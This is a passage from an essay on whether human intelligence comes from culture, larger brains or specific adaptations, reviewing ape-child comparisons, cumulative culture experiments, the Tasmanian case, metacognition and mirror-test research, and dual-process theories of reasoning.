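Tomasello's group tested the cultural hypothesis against the idea that people have more general intelligence. If people are better at everything, toddlers should beat apes by about the same margin on physical and social problems, but if the difference began with social skills, toddlers should be ahead only on the social ones. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The tasks included physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward and comparing quantities, and social ones, such as copying a demonstrated solution and following someone's gaze.

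| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The cultural hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the contrast is less clear than the averages suggest. The tie on causality depends on one trial, in which 74% of chimpanzees and only 23% of children used a stick to reach a reward. Without that trial, children would have averaged 80% on causality and chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that children's advantage might therefore lie in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds.

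The social average also depends heavily on just three social learning trials, which make up a third of it. Without them, the social gap between children and chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. Guessing makes the physical gap look smaller, because participants could succeed by chance on 90% of the physical tasks but only 33% of the social ones. If a guess is right half the time, a 20-point difference in how often two groups know the answer becomes a 10-point difference in their scores.

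Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that such studies compare apes and children with different backgrounds and test them under different conditions. They list nine comparisons, including Herrmann and colleagues' study, in which the apes lived in institutions and the children lived with families. People had pointed things out to the children all their lives. The apes were tested through mesh or a barrier, and those in Herrmann and colleagues' study were 3 to 21 years old. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of these worries. Their apes had grown up in close contact with people and approached new things more boldly than the children did, and temperament didn't predict social scores for apes or children.

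Upbringing still seems to matter a great deal. Russell and colleagues (2011) gave similar tests to apes raised in ordinary captivity and apes raised with intensive human communication. The second group did clearly better, especially on communication, and scored much like the two-and-a-half-year-olds. This weakens the claim that children's lead shows an inherited social adaptation. It also supports the idea that culture makes minds more capable, since even apes benefit from it.

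The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers matched them on physical problems with a quarter of the experience. Supporters of capacity can reasonably argue that this suggests faster learning. Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) later compared 48 children with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged two to four. At two, the children were ahead only on social tasks. By four, they were also ahead on physical tasks, because the apes had barely improved on those. Social skills appear to come first in children, but their later lead in physical skills could come either from what they had learned from other people or from a larger brain with more time to learn.

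Breeding provides better evidence that social skill can change separately from brain size. MacLean describes foxes that became more responsive to human communication than foxes from an unselected line, although experimenters had bred them for tameness and not for understanding gestures. Dogs also do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, despite having much smaller brains. Most dogs, however, have had a lifetime of practice with people.

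### A puzzle box in three stages

A single demonstration can't show whether knowledge builds up. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave animals and children a box in which each solution built on the one before. Sliding a door gave a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

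The participants worked in groups. After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four more had reached the second. In four other groups, the researchers first trained a chimpanzee to complete all three stages, but watching her helped the rest very little. Capuchin monkeys had 53 hours with the box, and none got past the second stage. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached the third stage in two and a half hours.

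The children taught each other, with instructions like "push that button there", and matched one another's actions. They also gave away 215 of their stickers. The researchers saw no animal teach another or voluntarily give food away. Every child who reached the third stage had been taught, had received a gift or had mostly matched what others did. Of the eight children who solved nothing, seven had none of this support. Dean and colleagues also tested several rival explanations and found no sign that theft, domineering group members or satisfaction with the first reward had held the animals back.

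The study shows a large difference in performance, but its explanation for it is less secure. Children who copied well may have succeeded because they were cleverer. Dean and colleagues concede this, but answer that cleverness can't explain why children who received teaching and gifts did better, since those came from someone else. But a child who spends longer at the box has more chances both to receive help and to solve it. The 15 successful children also came from only five groups, so one talkative or friendly group could affect several results.

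In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner suggested that children might share less if the rewards were sweets. She also thought the results didn't show that chimpanzees completely lack cumulative culture, since they can imitate and may even teach, but need more time and demonstrations. Greater capacity could also account for part of the children's lead, because solving the third stage requires remembering more steps than solving the first.

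### Why copying accurately matters so much

The children's advantage would matter more over many generations than it did in one afternoon. Suppose a skill has 100 steps, and each learner picks up 90% of what the previous person knew. After the skill has been passed on ten times, about 35 steps survive (100 × 0.9^10). If each learner picks up 99%, about 90 survive.

People also invent things. Let K be the number of skills a group has, f the share that passes to the next generation, and i the number of new skills each generation adds:

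K(next) = f × K + i

The number of skills a group holds, K, stops growing when inventions just replace losses. This happens at K = i/(1 − f), where i is the number of inventions per generation and f is the fraction of skills successfully copied. With one invention per generation, a group that copies 90% of its skills can hold at most 10, while one that copies 99% can hold 100. Raising fidelity by a tenth raises the ceiling tenfold because it cuts the loss from 10% to 1%.

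| | 90% fidelity | 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a skill left after 10 transmissions | 35% | 90% |
| Share left after 50 transmissions | 0.5% | 61% |
| Skills after 10 generations, starting from none | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| Skills after 100 generations | 10 | 63 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 100 |

The two groups would look so similar for the first ten generations that an archaeologist might not be able to tell them apart. A small change in how well people copied could therefore have come long before any burst of new tools. In a simulation where people could also combine and modify old traits, Lewis and Laland (2012) found that copying accuracy had a larger effect than the rate of invention on how much culture accumulated.

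Humans copy each other faithfully partly because they imitate even actions that seem pointless. Laland and Seed describe experiments in which people copied an unnecessary action, such as tapping a box before raking out a reward, while chimpanzees skipped it. Skipping it is more efficient with a simple box. But when nobody can see why a step works, as with soaking a poisonous root, a learner who skips steps that seem pointless may skip an essential one.

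However, people can copy skills more accurately without any change in anyone's brain. Suppose a learner misses 10% of a skill with one patient teacher, and a second independently fills in 90% of what the first missed. The learner now misses only 1%. MacLean notes that intolerance between chimpanzees can stop them from learning from each other at all, because they can't get close enough to watch. A calmer temperament might have contributed as much to human culture as a larger memory.

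### Bees and chimpanzees that learned what they hadn't invented

For years, many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not have worked out alone. The University of St Andrews' *Do as I do* (2024) describes a theory called the zone of latent solutions, which holds that apes in a group each reinvent the behaviours they appear to copy. In March 2024, two studies challenged this.

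In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box with two tabs. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could move a red tab to uncover sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours spread over 12 to 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even the bees trained as demonstrators didn't learn to push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Then 15 untrained bees each foraged alongside a demonstrator, and five learned the whole sequence without getting a reward for the first step.

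The bees may not have needed to understand or imitate anything. All five that learned to open the box had demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs and pushed both in one movement. Learners that followed close behind made nearly the same movement and then found the sugar. None of the five bees paired with a demonstrator that pushed the tabs separately learned to open the box. Bridges and colleagues didn't test whether a colony would keep up the habit, and they can't rule out that one bee in a million might discover the solution alone. But the bees, whose brains are far smaller than any ape's, did learn something from others that they hadn't found for themselves.

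van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a puzzle box and everything they needed to operate it. In three months nobody managed it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to work the box. They learned along the lines of who spent time near whom, as one would expect if they were learning socially. Observations from the wild agree with this. Hobaiter, Poisot and colleagues (2014), in *Social Network Analysis Shows Direct Evidence for Social Transmission of Tool Use*, traced the use of moss as a drinking sponge as it spread through a community in the same way. Another wild group, described in Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use*, didn't start cracking nuts when researchers supplied nuts and stones, although a nearby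 community cracks them.

A chimpanzee that hasn't solved a problem after three months might still solve it later. The review *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes captive chimpanzees that had no demonstrator but eventually worked out most of the methods that others had learned by watching. Van Leeuwen himself said in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate* that people are much more inclined than chimpanzees to learn socially, and that the main reasons for the difference in culture may lie elsewhere.

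Morgan and Feldman responded to findings like these in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) by giving up the older claim that only people accumulate culture or copy accurately. For millions of years, for example, leafcutter ants have passed on the fungus they farm, with each new queen carrying a piece of it from her mother's nest. Morgan and Feldman think human culture is special because it has no obvious limit. The ants' inheritance concerns fungus, but people can pass on methods for farming fungus, composing music or splitting atoms, and each opens up further possibilities. They suggest that this depends on being able to hold in mind a long plan with goals nested inside other goals.

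If that is right, the bee and chimpanzee experiments remove one supposed barrier, but the larger difference remains. The question then shifts from copying to whether an animal can hold a nested plan, and so back to whether a bigger memory would be enough.

### Did Tasmanians lose skills because they were few?

If most human ability comes from culture, a group could lose abilities without any change in its members' brains. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the approximately 4,000 Tasmanians had a toolkit of about two dozen items, while Aboriginal people across the strait had those and many more. Archaeologists had found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish, but stopped doing both between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago.

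Henrich's model assumes that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, by a typical amount α, but results vary by an amount β, and occasionally someone surpasses the model. With N learners, average skill changes each generation by

−α + β × (ln N + 0.577)

More learners means more chances of a lucky improvement. Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, is e^(α/β − 0.577), and declines in any smaller population. This critical size is about 620 people for a skill with an α/β of 7, and about 4,550 for a harder skill with a ratio of 9. With these illustrative values, 4,000 Tasmanians would keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one.

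Critics dispute both the model and the history. Read (2006) argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend mainly on their environment, since people who risk starving if a hunt fails need more specialised gear. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the model's result depends on learners finding and copying the best expert. Where children mostly learn from their parents, a larger population helps much less. The Tasmanians' giving up fish may have been a sensible switch to fattier food such as seal. Ian Gilligan has linked the bone tools to making warm clothing, which mattered less after the ice age, although people kept making the tools for thousands of years after it ended. Some mainland tools may date from after the seas rose, in which case Tasmanians never had them.

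Comparisons between other societies give mixed results. Kline and Boyd (2010) counted types of fishing tool in ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations tended to have more, from 13 on Malekula, with 1,100 inhabitants, to 71 in Hawaii, with 275,000. But Yap had 43 types for about 4,800 people, and the Trobriand Islands only 19 for 8,000. Several studies of hunter-gatherers have found no effect of population size. In the laboratory, Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to design a virtual arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and larger groups were better at preserving the net design. A small population can probably lead a society to lose difficult skills, but Tasmania is weak evidence for this because too many other explanations fit.

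### Did culture or larger brains come first?

Henrich and others argue that culture drove brain growth. Once there were useful things to learn, people who could learn and remember more of them left more children. Larger brains then supported more culture, which favored still larger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) showed with a mathematical model that this feedback can work. The opposing view is that brains grew for other reasons and culture expanded rapidly once they were big enough.

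The feedback theory has trouble explaining how the process started. Boyd and Richerson (1996) pointed out that the first individual born with a talent for copying complicated skills would have found no complicated skills to copy. Her extra brain tissue would use energy and bring little benefit, so selection would remove the talent before any culture could build up. This would explain why many animals learn from each other but few build on what they learn. The first steps must have been favored for some other reason, such as better memory for finding food, an ability to infer others' thoughts that helped against rivals, or a tolerance of others that required hardly any extra brain tissue.

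Street and colleagues (2017) found that primate species with more reported social learning tend to have larger brains and longer lives, but comparing living species doesn't show which came first. González-Forero and Gardner (2018) instead calculated what kinds of problem would make a human-sized brain worth the energy it uses. Their best fit was 60% ecological problems faced alone, 30% ecological problems faced with others, and 10% competition between groups. Culture plays an indirect role, because brains in the model reached human size only if individuals could keep gaining useful skills as their brains grew, and learning from others would make that easier.

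The dates are more informative, though they cover only stone tools. Paige and Perreault (2024) analysed how many steps it took to make tools from 57 sites, and found that complexity did not rise well above what one person might invent until about 600,000 years ago. Brains had been growing for over a million years by then, which counts against cumulative culture as the cause of the early growth. Herrmann and colleagues also doubt that *Homo erectus*, an earlier and smaller-brained human species, had the special social skills they propose, since its groups show few signs of distinct cultures. But simple social learning could already have made a better memory useful, and skills with plants, fibres and wood have mostly left no trace. The later brain growth, in the Middle Pleistocene, coincides with the more complex tools, and the feedback theory looks plausible for that period.

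Knowing whether culture or brain growth came first would explain why human brains grew, but not what the growth contributed to intelligence. Culture could have selected for brains that were simply larger, in which case people's abilities would come from both scale and other people's knowledge. Or it could have selected for particular changes, such as more accurate imitation or closer attention to teachers, and the extra neurons would have contributed much less.

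## Do metacognition and a concept of self set humans apart?

Anyone who learns from others has to judge when their own knowledge falls short and when to trust someone else's. This takes metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental states, such as confidence, and use the result to control behavior. People who think human intelligence needed specific adaptations sometimes name metacognition as one of them. Another candidate is a self-concept, a representation of oneself as a lasting individual with particular knowledge, abilities and limits.

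### Two kinds of metacognition

A skilled typist who hits a wrong key tends to press the next one slightly late, even if she hasn't noticed the mistake. Some process in her brain has detected the error and slowed her down, though she can't report it. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, count this as implicit metacognition. They define a process as metacognitive if it uses a representation of some property of another mental process. For example, the average firing rate of a group of visual neurons may represent the length of a line. If the rates vary widely across the group, the estimate is unreliable, and a brain that gives it less weight for that reason is using metacognition.

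Explicit metacognition puts a judgement such as "I'm not sure" into working memory, where a person can think about it and report it. This process is slower than implicit metacognition and works less well when working memory is occupied with something else.

If implicit metacognition already guides behaviour, the purpose of explicit metacognition is not obvious. Shea and colleagues suggest that it lets people cooperate. Learning processes in one brain can use any signal in that brain but have no access to signals in another. If two hunters glimpse a rabbit in different places, they should follow whoever saw it more clearly, so they have to tell each other how sure they are. In experiments, pairs of people do better at judging what they have seen when they tell each other how confident they are.

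Not everyone accepts that the implicit kind is metacognition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a dispute in which one side, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, reserves the word for judgements about one's own mind. They argue that a broader definition might include even keeping one's balance, which also relies on unconscious predictions. The other side replies that metacognition assesses the quality of information, which keeping one's balance does not. Depending on the definition, many animals have metacognition or perhaps only people do, so it is safer to ask about each kind separately.

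### Measuring confidence separately from skill

Someone can be good at a task and bad at knowing when she is wrong. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions. Both get 70 right and say they are sure of 70 answers.

| Answers | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 63 | 49 |
| Right and unsure | 7 | 21 |
| Wrong and sure | 7 | 21 |
| Wrong and unsure | 23 | 9 |

Anna is right 90% of the time when she is sure and 23% of the time when she is unsure. Ben is right 70% of the time either way, so his confidence doesn't indicate whether he is right. One common measure of this difference is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Anna scores 0.83 and Ben scores 0.50, the level expected by chance.

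Psychologists call this property sensitivity and distinguish it from bias, the tendency to be more or less confident overall. Anna and Ben have the same bias. If Ben became sure of all 100 answers, his bias would change but his sensitivity would stay at 0.50.

Sensitivity is useful when people can skip questions. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer nothing and a skipped question half a point. If Anna and Ben each skip the 30 questions they are unsure about, Anna's score rises from 70 to 78 and Ben's falls to 64.

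There is a complication, because people who see or remember something more clearly also find their mistakes easier to spot. Researchers therefore adjust the difficulty until everyone is equally accurate, or they calculate the ratio

meta-d′ / d′

d′ measures how well a person can tell two kinds of stimulus apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means the person's confidence uses all the information behind her decisions, whereas Ben's ratio would be 0.

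### Monkeys that decline a test

Animals can't say how sure they are, but they can skip questions. In tests that David Smith and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a monkey could judge whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled with dots, or decline to answer and move on. Monkeys declined mostly when the density was near the boundary between sparse and dense, as people did.

Le Pelley (2012) showed with computer simulations that simple reward learning could produce the same pattern. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the monkey, a wrong answer is worth −1 because a time-out follows, and declining is worth 0.2. On an easy box, where the monkey is right 95% of the time, answering is worth 0.9 on average. Near the boundary, where it is right half the time, answering is worth 0 on average. A monkey that just remembers how well each response has paid off at each density will therefore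 decline the hard boxes without monitoring its own mind.

Later experiments made that explanation harder to defend. Hampton (2001) showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose between a memory test and a smaller but certain reward. They had to choose before they saw the test, so they could not judge its difficulty from the screen. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on trials where he gave them no choice, and they declined the test more often when he had shown no picture. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) taught monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks and then moved them to a memory task. The monkeys bet sensibly there too, although they had not previously been rewarded for betting on that task.

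Recordings from rats' brains support this. While rats sorted smells into categories, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, fired at rates that tracked how certain the decision was, and recent rewards did not explain the differences in firing rate. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang and colleagues, 2020) also cites experiments in which switching off parts of the prefrontal cortex in rodents and monkeys made the animals' confidence less accurate without worsening their performance on the task.

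These results are good evidence that animals have implicit metacognition. They don't show explicit metacognition, because an internal signal of high confidence could trigger reward-seeking automatically. Shea and colleagues propose a test to distinguish the two, in which an animal has to learn that seeking the reward succeeds after decisions it is unsure of and fails after decisions it is sure of. People could learn that rule by noticing their own uncertainty and reversing how they respond to it.

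Children also develop implicit metacognition first. According to the encyclopedia, 20-month-olds turn to a parent for help when they can't remember where a toy is, though they don't yet talk about their mental states. Three-year-olds can skip questions sensibly even if they fail tests of understanding what other people believe.

### Chimpanzees whose evidence fell apart

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim for animals in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*. They tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. An experimenter hid food in one of two places, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose. She then gave a clue that favoured the other place and let it choose again. A strong clue might be seeing the food, and a weak one hearing a shaken box rattle. The 15 chimpanzees switched much more often when the strong clue came second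 than when it came first.

An animal could revise some beliefs without thinking about evidence. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* gives the example of someone who believes there are tomatoes in the pantry, looks, finds none and changes her mind. She only has to respond to what she sees. Learning that her original reason was bad is different, because it isn't direct evidence of where any tomatoes are.

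The researchers therefore undermined the first clue. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a talk on the research, describes the experiment with 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that place. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In another version, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter took out a stone. For comparison, she sometimes revealed a clear screen instead of the picture, or a leaf, which could not have made the noise, instead of the stone. The chimpanzees switched their choice more often after the picture or the stone, and the effect was about the same for sights and sounds. By contrast, *Nonverbal Rationality?* found that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs responded to unreliability, but not in this selective way.

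Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees weigh pieces of evidence against each other metacognitively. One of them, Jan Engelmann, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some kind of reflection.

But a chimpanzee might succeed by thinking only about the boxes. If a stone made the noise, the noise is no longer a sign of an apple, and the animal can work that out without considering its own beliefs. A better test would let it give up something small for another look. An animal that realises it no longer knows where the food is should sometimes make that trade, and should make it less often after the leaf than after the stone. In simpler tests, apes are already more likely to bend down and look into a tube before choosing if they haven't seen where the food went.

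The chimpanzees also took some account of others' evidence. They changed their choice more often when only a competitor had evidence than when only they did, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.043). Schleihauf suggests that people still differ because they "give and ask for reasons". That would make the human difference explicit metacognition that people share with one another, as Shea and colleagues also propose.

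### Where does the human form come from?

Researchers have proposed at least three origins for explicit metacognition. One possibility is that it is an evolved faculty. Shea and colleagues suggest that it arose because it made cooperation more effective, and that natural selection, culture or both could have produced it. If natural selection was mainly responsible, people inherit a mechanism that brings signals about their own thinking into working memory.

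Fletcher and Carruthers (2012), in *Metacognition and reasoning*, argue that humans have no evolved mechanism for monitoring their own reasoning. They describe a "cobbled-together skill", a set of self-management strategies that people develop on their own and learn from others. Examples might include rereading a question before answering it and sleeping on a big decision. Together, these strategies do roughly what an evolved faculty would do.

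Heyes and colleagues agree that learning is crucial but give culture the main role. They argue that children learn from other people how to distinguish uncertainty from feelings like fear, interpret it and express it in ways others understand. For instance, teachers warn pupils that if a multiple-choice question seems easy, they may have missed a trap. Groups with better ways of thinking about thinking may also have passed them on more successfully, so the skill could have improved over generations.

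The three accounts make different predictions. The last row of the table draws out what each implies about scale.

| | Evolved faculty | Learned habits | Cultural skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across cultures | Much the same everywhere | Different collections of habits | Differences in how well confidence tracks accuracy |
| A child with little teaching | Develops it early anyway | Works out some habits alone | Gets little beyond the implicit kind |
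| An ape with a much larger brain | Lacks it without the inherited change | Could acquire it, given enough learning time | Could acquire it only from others who have it |

The best evidence for the cultural account comes from training. People usually treat a statement that is easy to read as more likely to be true. But in one experiment, people who were shown false statements that were easy to read and true ones that were hard to read began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In another, feedback on people's confidence in a perceptual task also improved their confidence judgements in a memory task, so they had learned something more general than how to do one task. In a third, people randomly assigned to practise mindfulness meditation later showed better metacognitive sensitivity in a memory test than people assigned to receive advice on nutrition.

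However, all of these participants already had explicit metacognition. Coaching makes people run faster, even though children start running without a coach. Similarly, the experiments show that other people can improve explicit metacognition, but not that we first acquire it from them.

Heyes and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that nobody had compared metacognitive sensitivity across cultures or studied it in twins. Others have since done both. Van der Plas and colleagues (2022) found higher sensitivity in students in Beijing than in similar students in London, mainly because the Beijing students were better at recognising their mistakes. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that genes explained most of the differences in how well people did a task, while the environment that twins share had more influence on how well they judged their own performance.

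Both results favour learning over a fixed faculty, but they concern differences between people, so everyone might still inherit the same basic mechanism and learn to use it with varying skill, much as people inherit vocal cords and learn different accents. This mixed account fits the evidence at least as well as any of the three, but it doesn't specify how large the inherited part is. If that part is small, a larger ape brain might have needed only the right social environment to develop explicit metacognition.

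### The mirror test

An animal can be unsure about a choice without having a concept of itself, so a self-concept needs separate evidence. Most of that evidence comes from mirror tests. In 1970 Gordon Gallup gave four chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but they soon used it to look at parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put red dye, which they could neither feel nor smell, on one eyebrow and one ear. When they woke up and saw the mirror, they touched the marks. Two marked chimpanzees that had never used a mirror didn't touch the marks, and neither did monkeys, even after longer practice with a mirror.

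Orangutans and bonobos have since passed the mirror test, and gorillas have given mixed results. Results vary even among chimpanzees. Povinelli and colleagues (1993) tested about a hundred and found convincing signs of self-recognition in most young adults, but only in a minority of older ones.

For decades, researchers could treat the mirror test as a sign of advanced intelligence. Then Kohda and colleagues (2019) reported that cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, also passed. The researchers injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror, and three of four fish scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank. Critics, including Gallup, suspected that the fish felt the mark or were reacting to what looked like a parasite on another fish.

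Kohda's group dealt with much of this criticism in a second study, published in 2022. All 14 new fish scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, and none did so without the mirror. Seeing another fish with the same mark didn't make them scrape. Blue and green marks had no effect, presumably because they don't look like parasites. The fish seem to use the reflection to learn about their own bodies.

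Passing the mirror test doesn't necessarily show that an animal has a self-concept. An animal can pass by learning that the image in the mirror looks like it and moves when it does, without thinking of itself as having a past or knowledge that others lack. Children usually pass by the age of two. Povinelli and colleagues (1996) secretly put a sticker on a child's head during a game and played back a video of it a few minutes later. Most four-year-olds reached up for the sticker, but few younger children did, which suggests that children who recognise themselves in a live image can still fail to connect a recent recording with themselves.

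Failing the mirror test is even weaker evidence about self-concept than passing it. Broesch and colleagues (2011) gave a version of the test to 82 children in Kenya aged between one and a half and six, and only two passed. Most of them stood still and stared at their reflection. They may not have known what the experimenter expected, or whether they were allowed to remove the mark, so their failure doesn't show that they lacked a self-concept. Animals that fail can also learn to pass. Chang and colleagues (2015) shone an irritating laser at rhesus monkeys' faces while they sat in front of a mirror, so that they felt the spot and saw it at the same time. After several weeks of training, five of seven monkeys touched marks they could see but not feel, and used the mirror to inspect themselves, so their earlier failure wasn't due to an inability to learn the connection.

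### Did words for herself change Helen Keller?

A richer self-concept might depend on language. The American writer Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and had almost no language until she was six, when her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand. In *The World I Live In* (1908), Keller wrote that before her teacher came "I did not know that I am". She said she had had no will, only blind impulses, and began to think once she learned what "I" and "me" meant.

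Some people take this as evidence that words for oneself turn an impulsive creature into an agent. On this view, someone who can think "I" can treat her future self as the same person, and so make plans and keep to them. If so, apes lack a piece of knowledge that anyone can learn, and extra neurons matter mainly for learning it.

Keller's earlier memoir does not fit this well. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), she describes inventing signs for things she wanted, such as ice cream. She also locked her mother in the pantry. Soon after Sullivan arrived, Keller locked her in a room and hid the key. Hiding the key required some idea of what would happen next and how to influence it.

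Keller's later description is also a memory of early childhood, published more than 20 years afterwards. Most adults remember little from before the age of six, whether or not they had language at the time. Keller knew her memory could mislead her. At 11 she wrote a story she sincerely believed was her own, but it was very close to one someone had read to her years earlier.

Even if Keller's description is accurate, it can't show that "I" and "me" made the difference, because Sullivan also gave her hundreds of other words, a way to ask questions and the constant attention of an adult who could understand her. Keller had heard and spoken a little English before her illness, too. She is only one case, and Susan Schaller's *A Man Without Words* (1991) describes another, Ildefonso, a deaf man who learned his first language at 27. By then he had worked and travelled far from home, which takes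 some planning, though he too later found it hard to say what thinking had been like before he had language.

### Does either ability track brain size?

Researchers have tested self-control in dozens of species, but they have not done the same with decline tests, so we don't know how performance on them correlates with brain size. The scattered results don't suggest a close correlation. Rats, whose brains weigh about two grams, show good signs of implicit metacognition. Capuchin monkeys have brains more than 20 times as heavy, yet in Smith-style tests they use the decline response much less readily than rhesus monkeys do. Perry and Barron (2013) found that honeybees skip difficult choices, though simple reward learning could explain that.

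Performance on the mirror test doesn't correlate with brain size any better. Gorillas have larger brains than chimpanzees but pass less reliably, and cleaner wrasse can pass without special training, while rhesus monkeys, whose brains are far larger, needed weeks of it. Differences in motivation probably matter a great deal. Gorillas tend to avoid eye contact, which makes mirrors unpleasant for them, while cleaner wrasse look for spots on other fish when they feed.

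Implicit metacognition and recognising one's own body therefore don't require a brain nearly as large as a human's. The only clear evidence of explicit metacognition and a lasting self-concept comes from humans, who also have language, teachers and the most cortical neurons, so we can't tell by comparing species which of these was responsible.

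## Are attention control and type 2 reasoning separate adaptations?

Knowing that an answer might be wrong helps only if you can hold it back and work out a better one. Holding it back takes attention control, the ability to stay focused on a task and suppress distractions and habitual responses. Working out a better answer often takes type 2 reasoning, which is slow, step-by-step thinking that depends on working memory. Both could be adaptations that people have and apes lack, but they could also result from having enough capacity, or be methods that people teach one another.

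### What makes reasoning type 2?

By 2004 psychologists had produced at least 23 theories that divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define type 2 reasoning as thinking that requires working memory and involves cognitive decoupling, which means keeping an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. Type 1 processes start by themselves when triggered and make little use of working memory. They include emotional reactions and skills practised until they are automatic.

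Type 2 reasoning also tends to be slow, conscious and correct, but these features don't define it. An experienced doctor can recognise a disease correctly at a glance, and someone who reasons carefully can still be wrong. So a chimpanzee that hesitates before choosing correctly isn't necessarily using type 2 reasoning.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. Getting from there to the right answer takes three steps:

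1. Detect the error. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20.
2. Suppress the first answer, even though it still feels right.
3. Calculate. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1. So 2x + 1 = 1.10, and x is 0.05, or 5 cents.

People can partly detect an error in their reasoning and still fail to correct it. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) found that people who answered 10 cents were less sure of themselves than when they solved a similar problem with no tempting wrong answer, so they had partly detected the error. Meyer and Frederick (2023) found that many people stuck to 10 cents even after seeing the arithmetic that contradicts it.

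Some people don't need all three steps. Bago and De Neys (2019) had people answer under time pressure while remembering something else, then gave them time to think again. Many who ended up with the right answer had already given it the first time. Practice on similar problems may have turned their type 2 reasoning into an automatic, type 1 process.

### Two types or one continuum?

Critics argue that the two types are ends of a continuum, with people applying rules more or less carefully. Evans and Stanovich reply that this confuses types of thinking with styles. People vary continuously in how much effort they put into type 2 reasoning, but that doesn't make intuition a low-effort version of it.

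Some of their best evidence comes from arguments in which logic and belief conflict. In three experiments, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. For example, given that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, 71% accepted that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is true but doesn't follow.

| Share who accepted the conclusion | It follows | It doesn't follow |
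|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable conclusion | 56% | 10% |

On average, people accepted believable conclusions 47 percentage points more often than unbelievable ones, and logically valid conclusions 32 points more often than invalid ones. When people have to hurry or hold something else in memory, belief influences them more and logic less. Guessing alone can't explain this change, because it would shrink both effects.

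This is good evidence that logical reasoning depends on working memory in a way that belief doesn't. It is weaker evidence for two distinct types of process, because a single process could give the same results if it detects believability quickly and logic slowly. In Evans and Stanovich's model, intuition supplies a default answer that reasoning may override. *Only One* (2013), a commentary on their article, argues that this resembles the single-process theory they reject.

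If type 1 and type 2 reasoning lie on a continuum, that would fit the capacity view, since a larger brain could be further along it. But even if they are distinct, type 2 reasoning need not be a separate adaptation, because a process that needs working memory might appear as soon as an animal has enough of it.

### Can apes consider what might happen?

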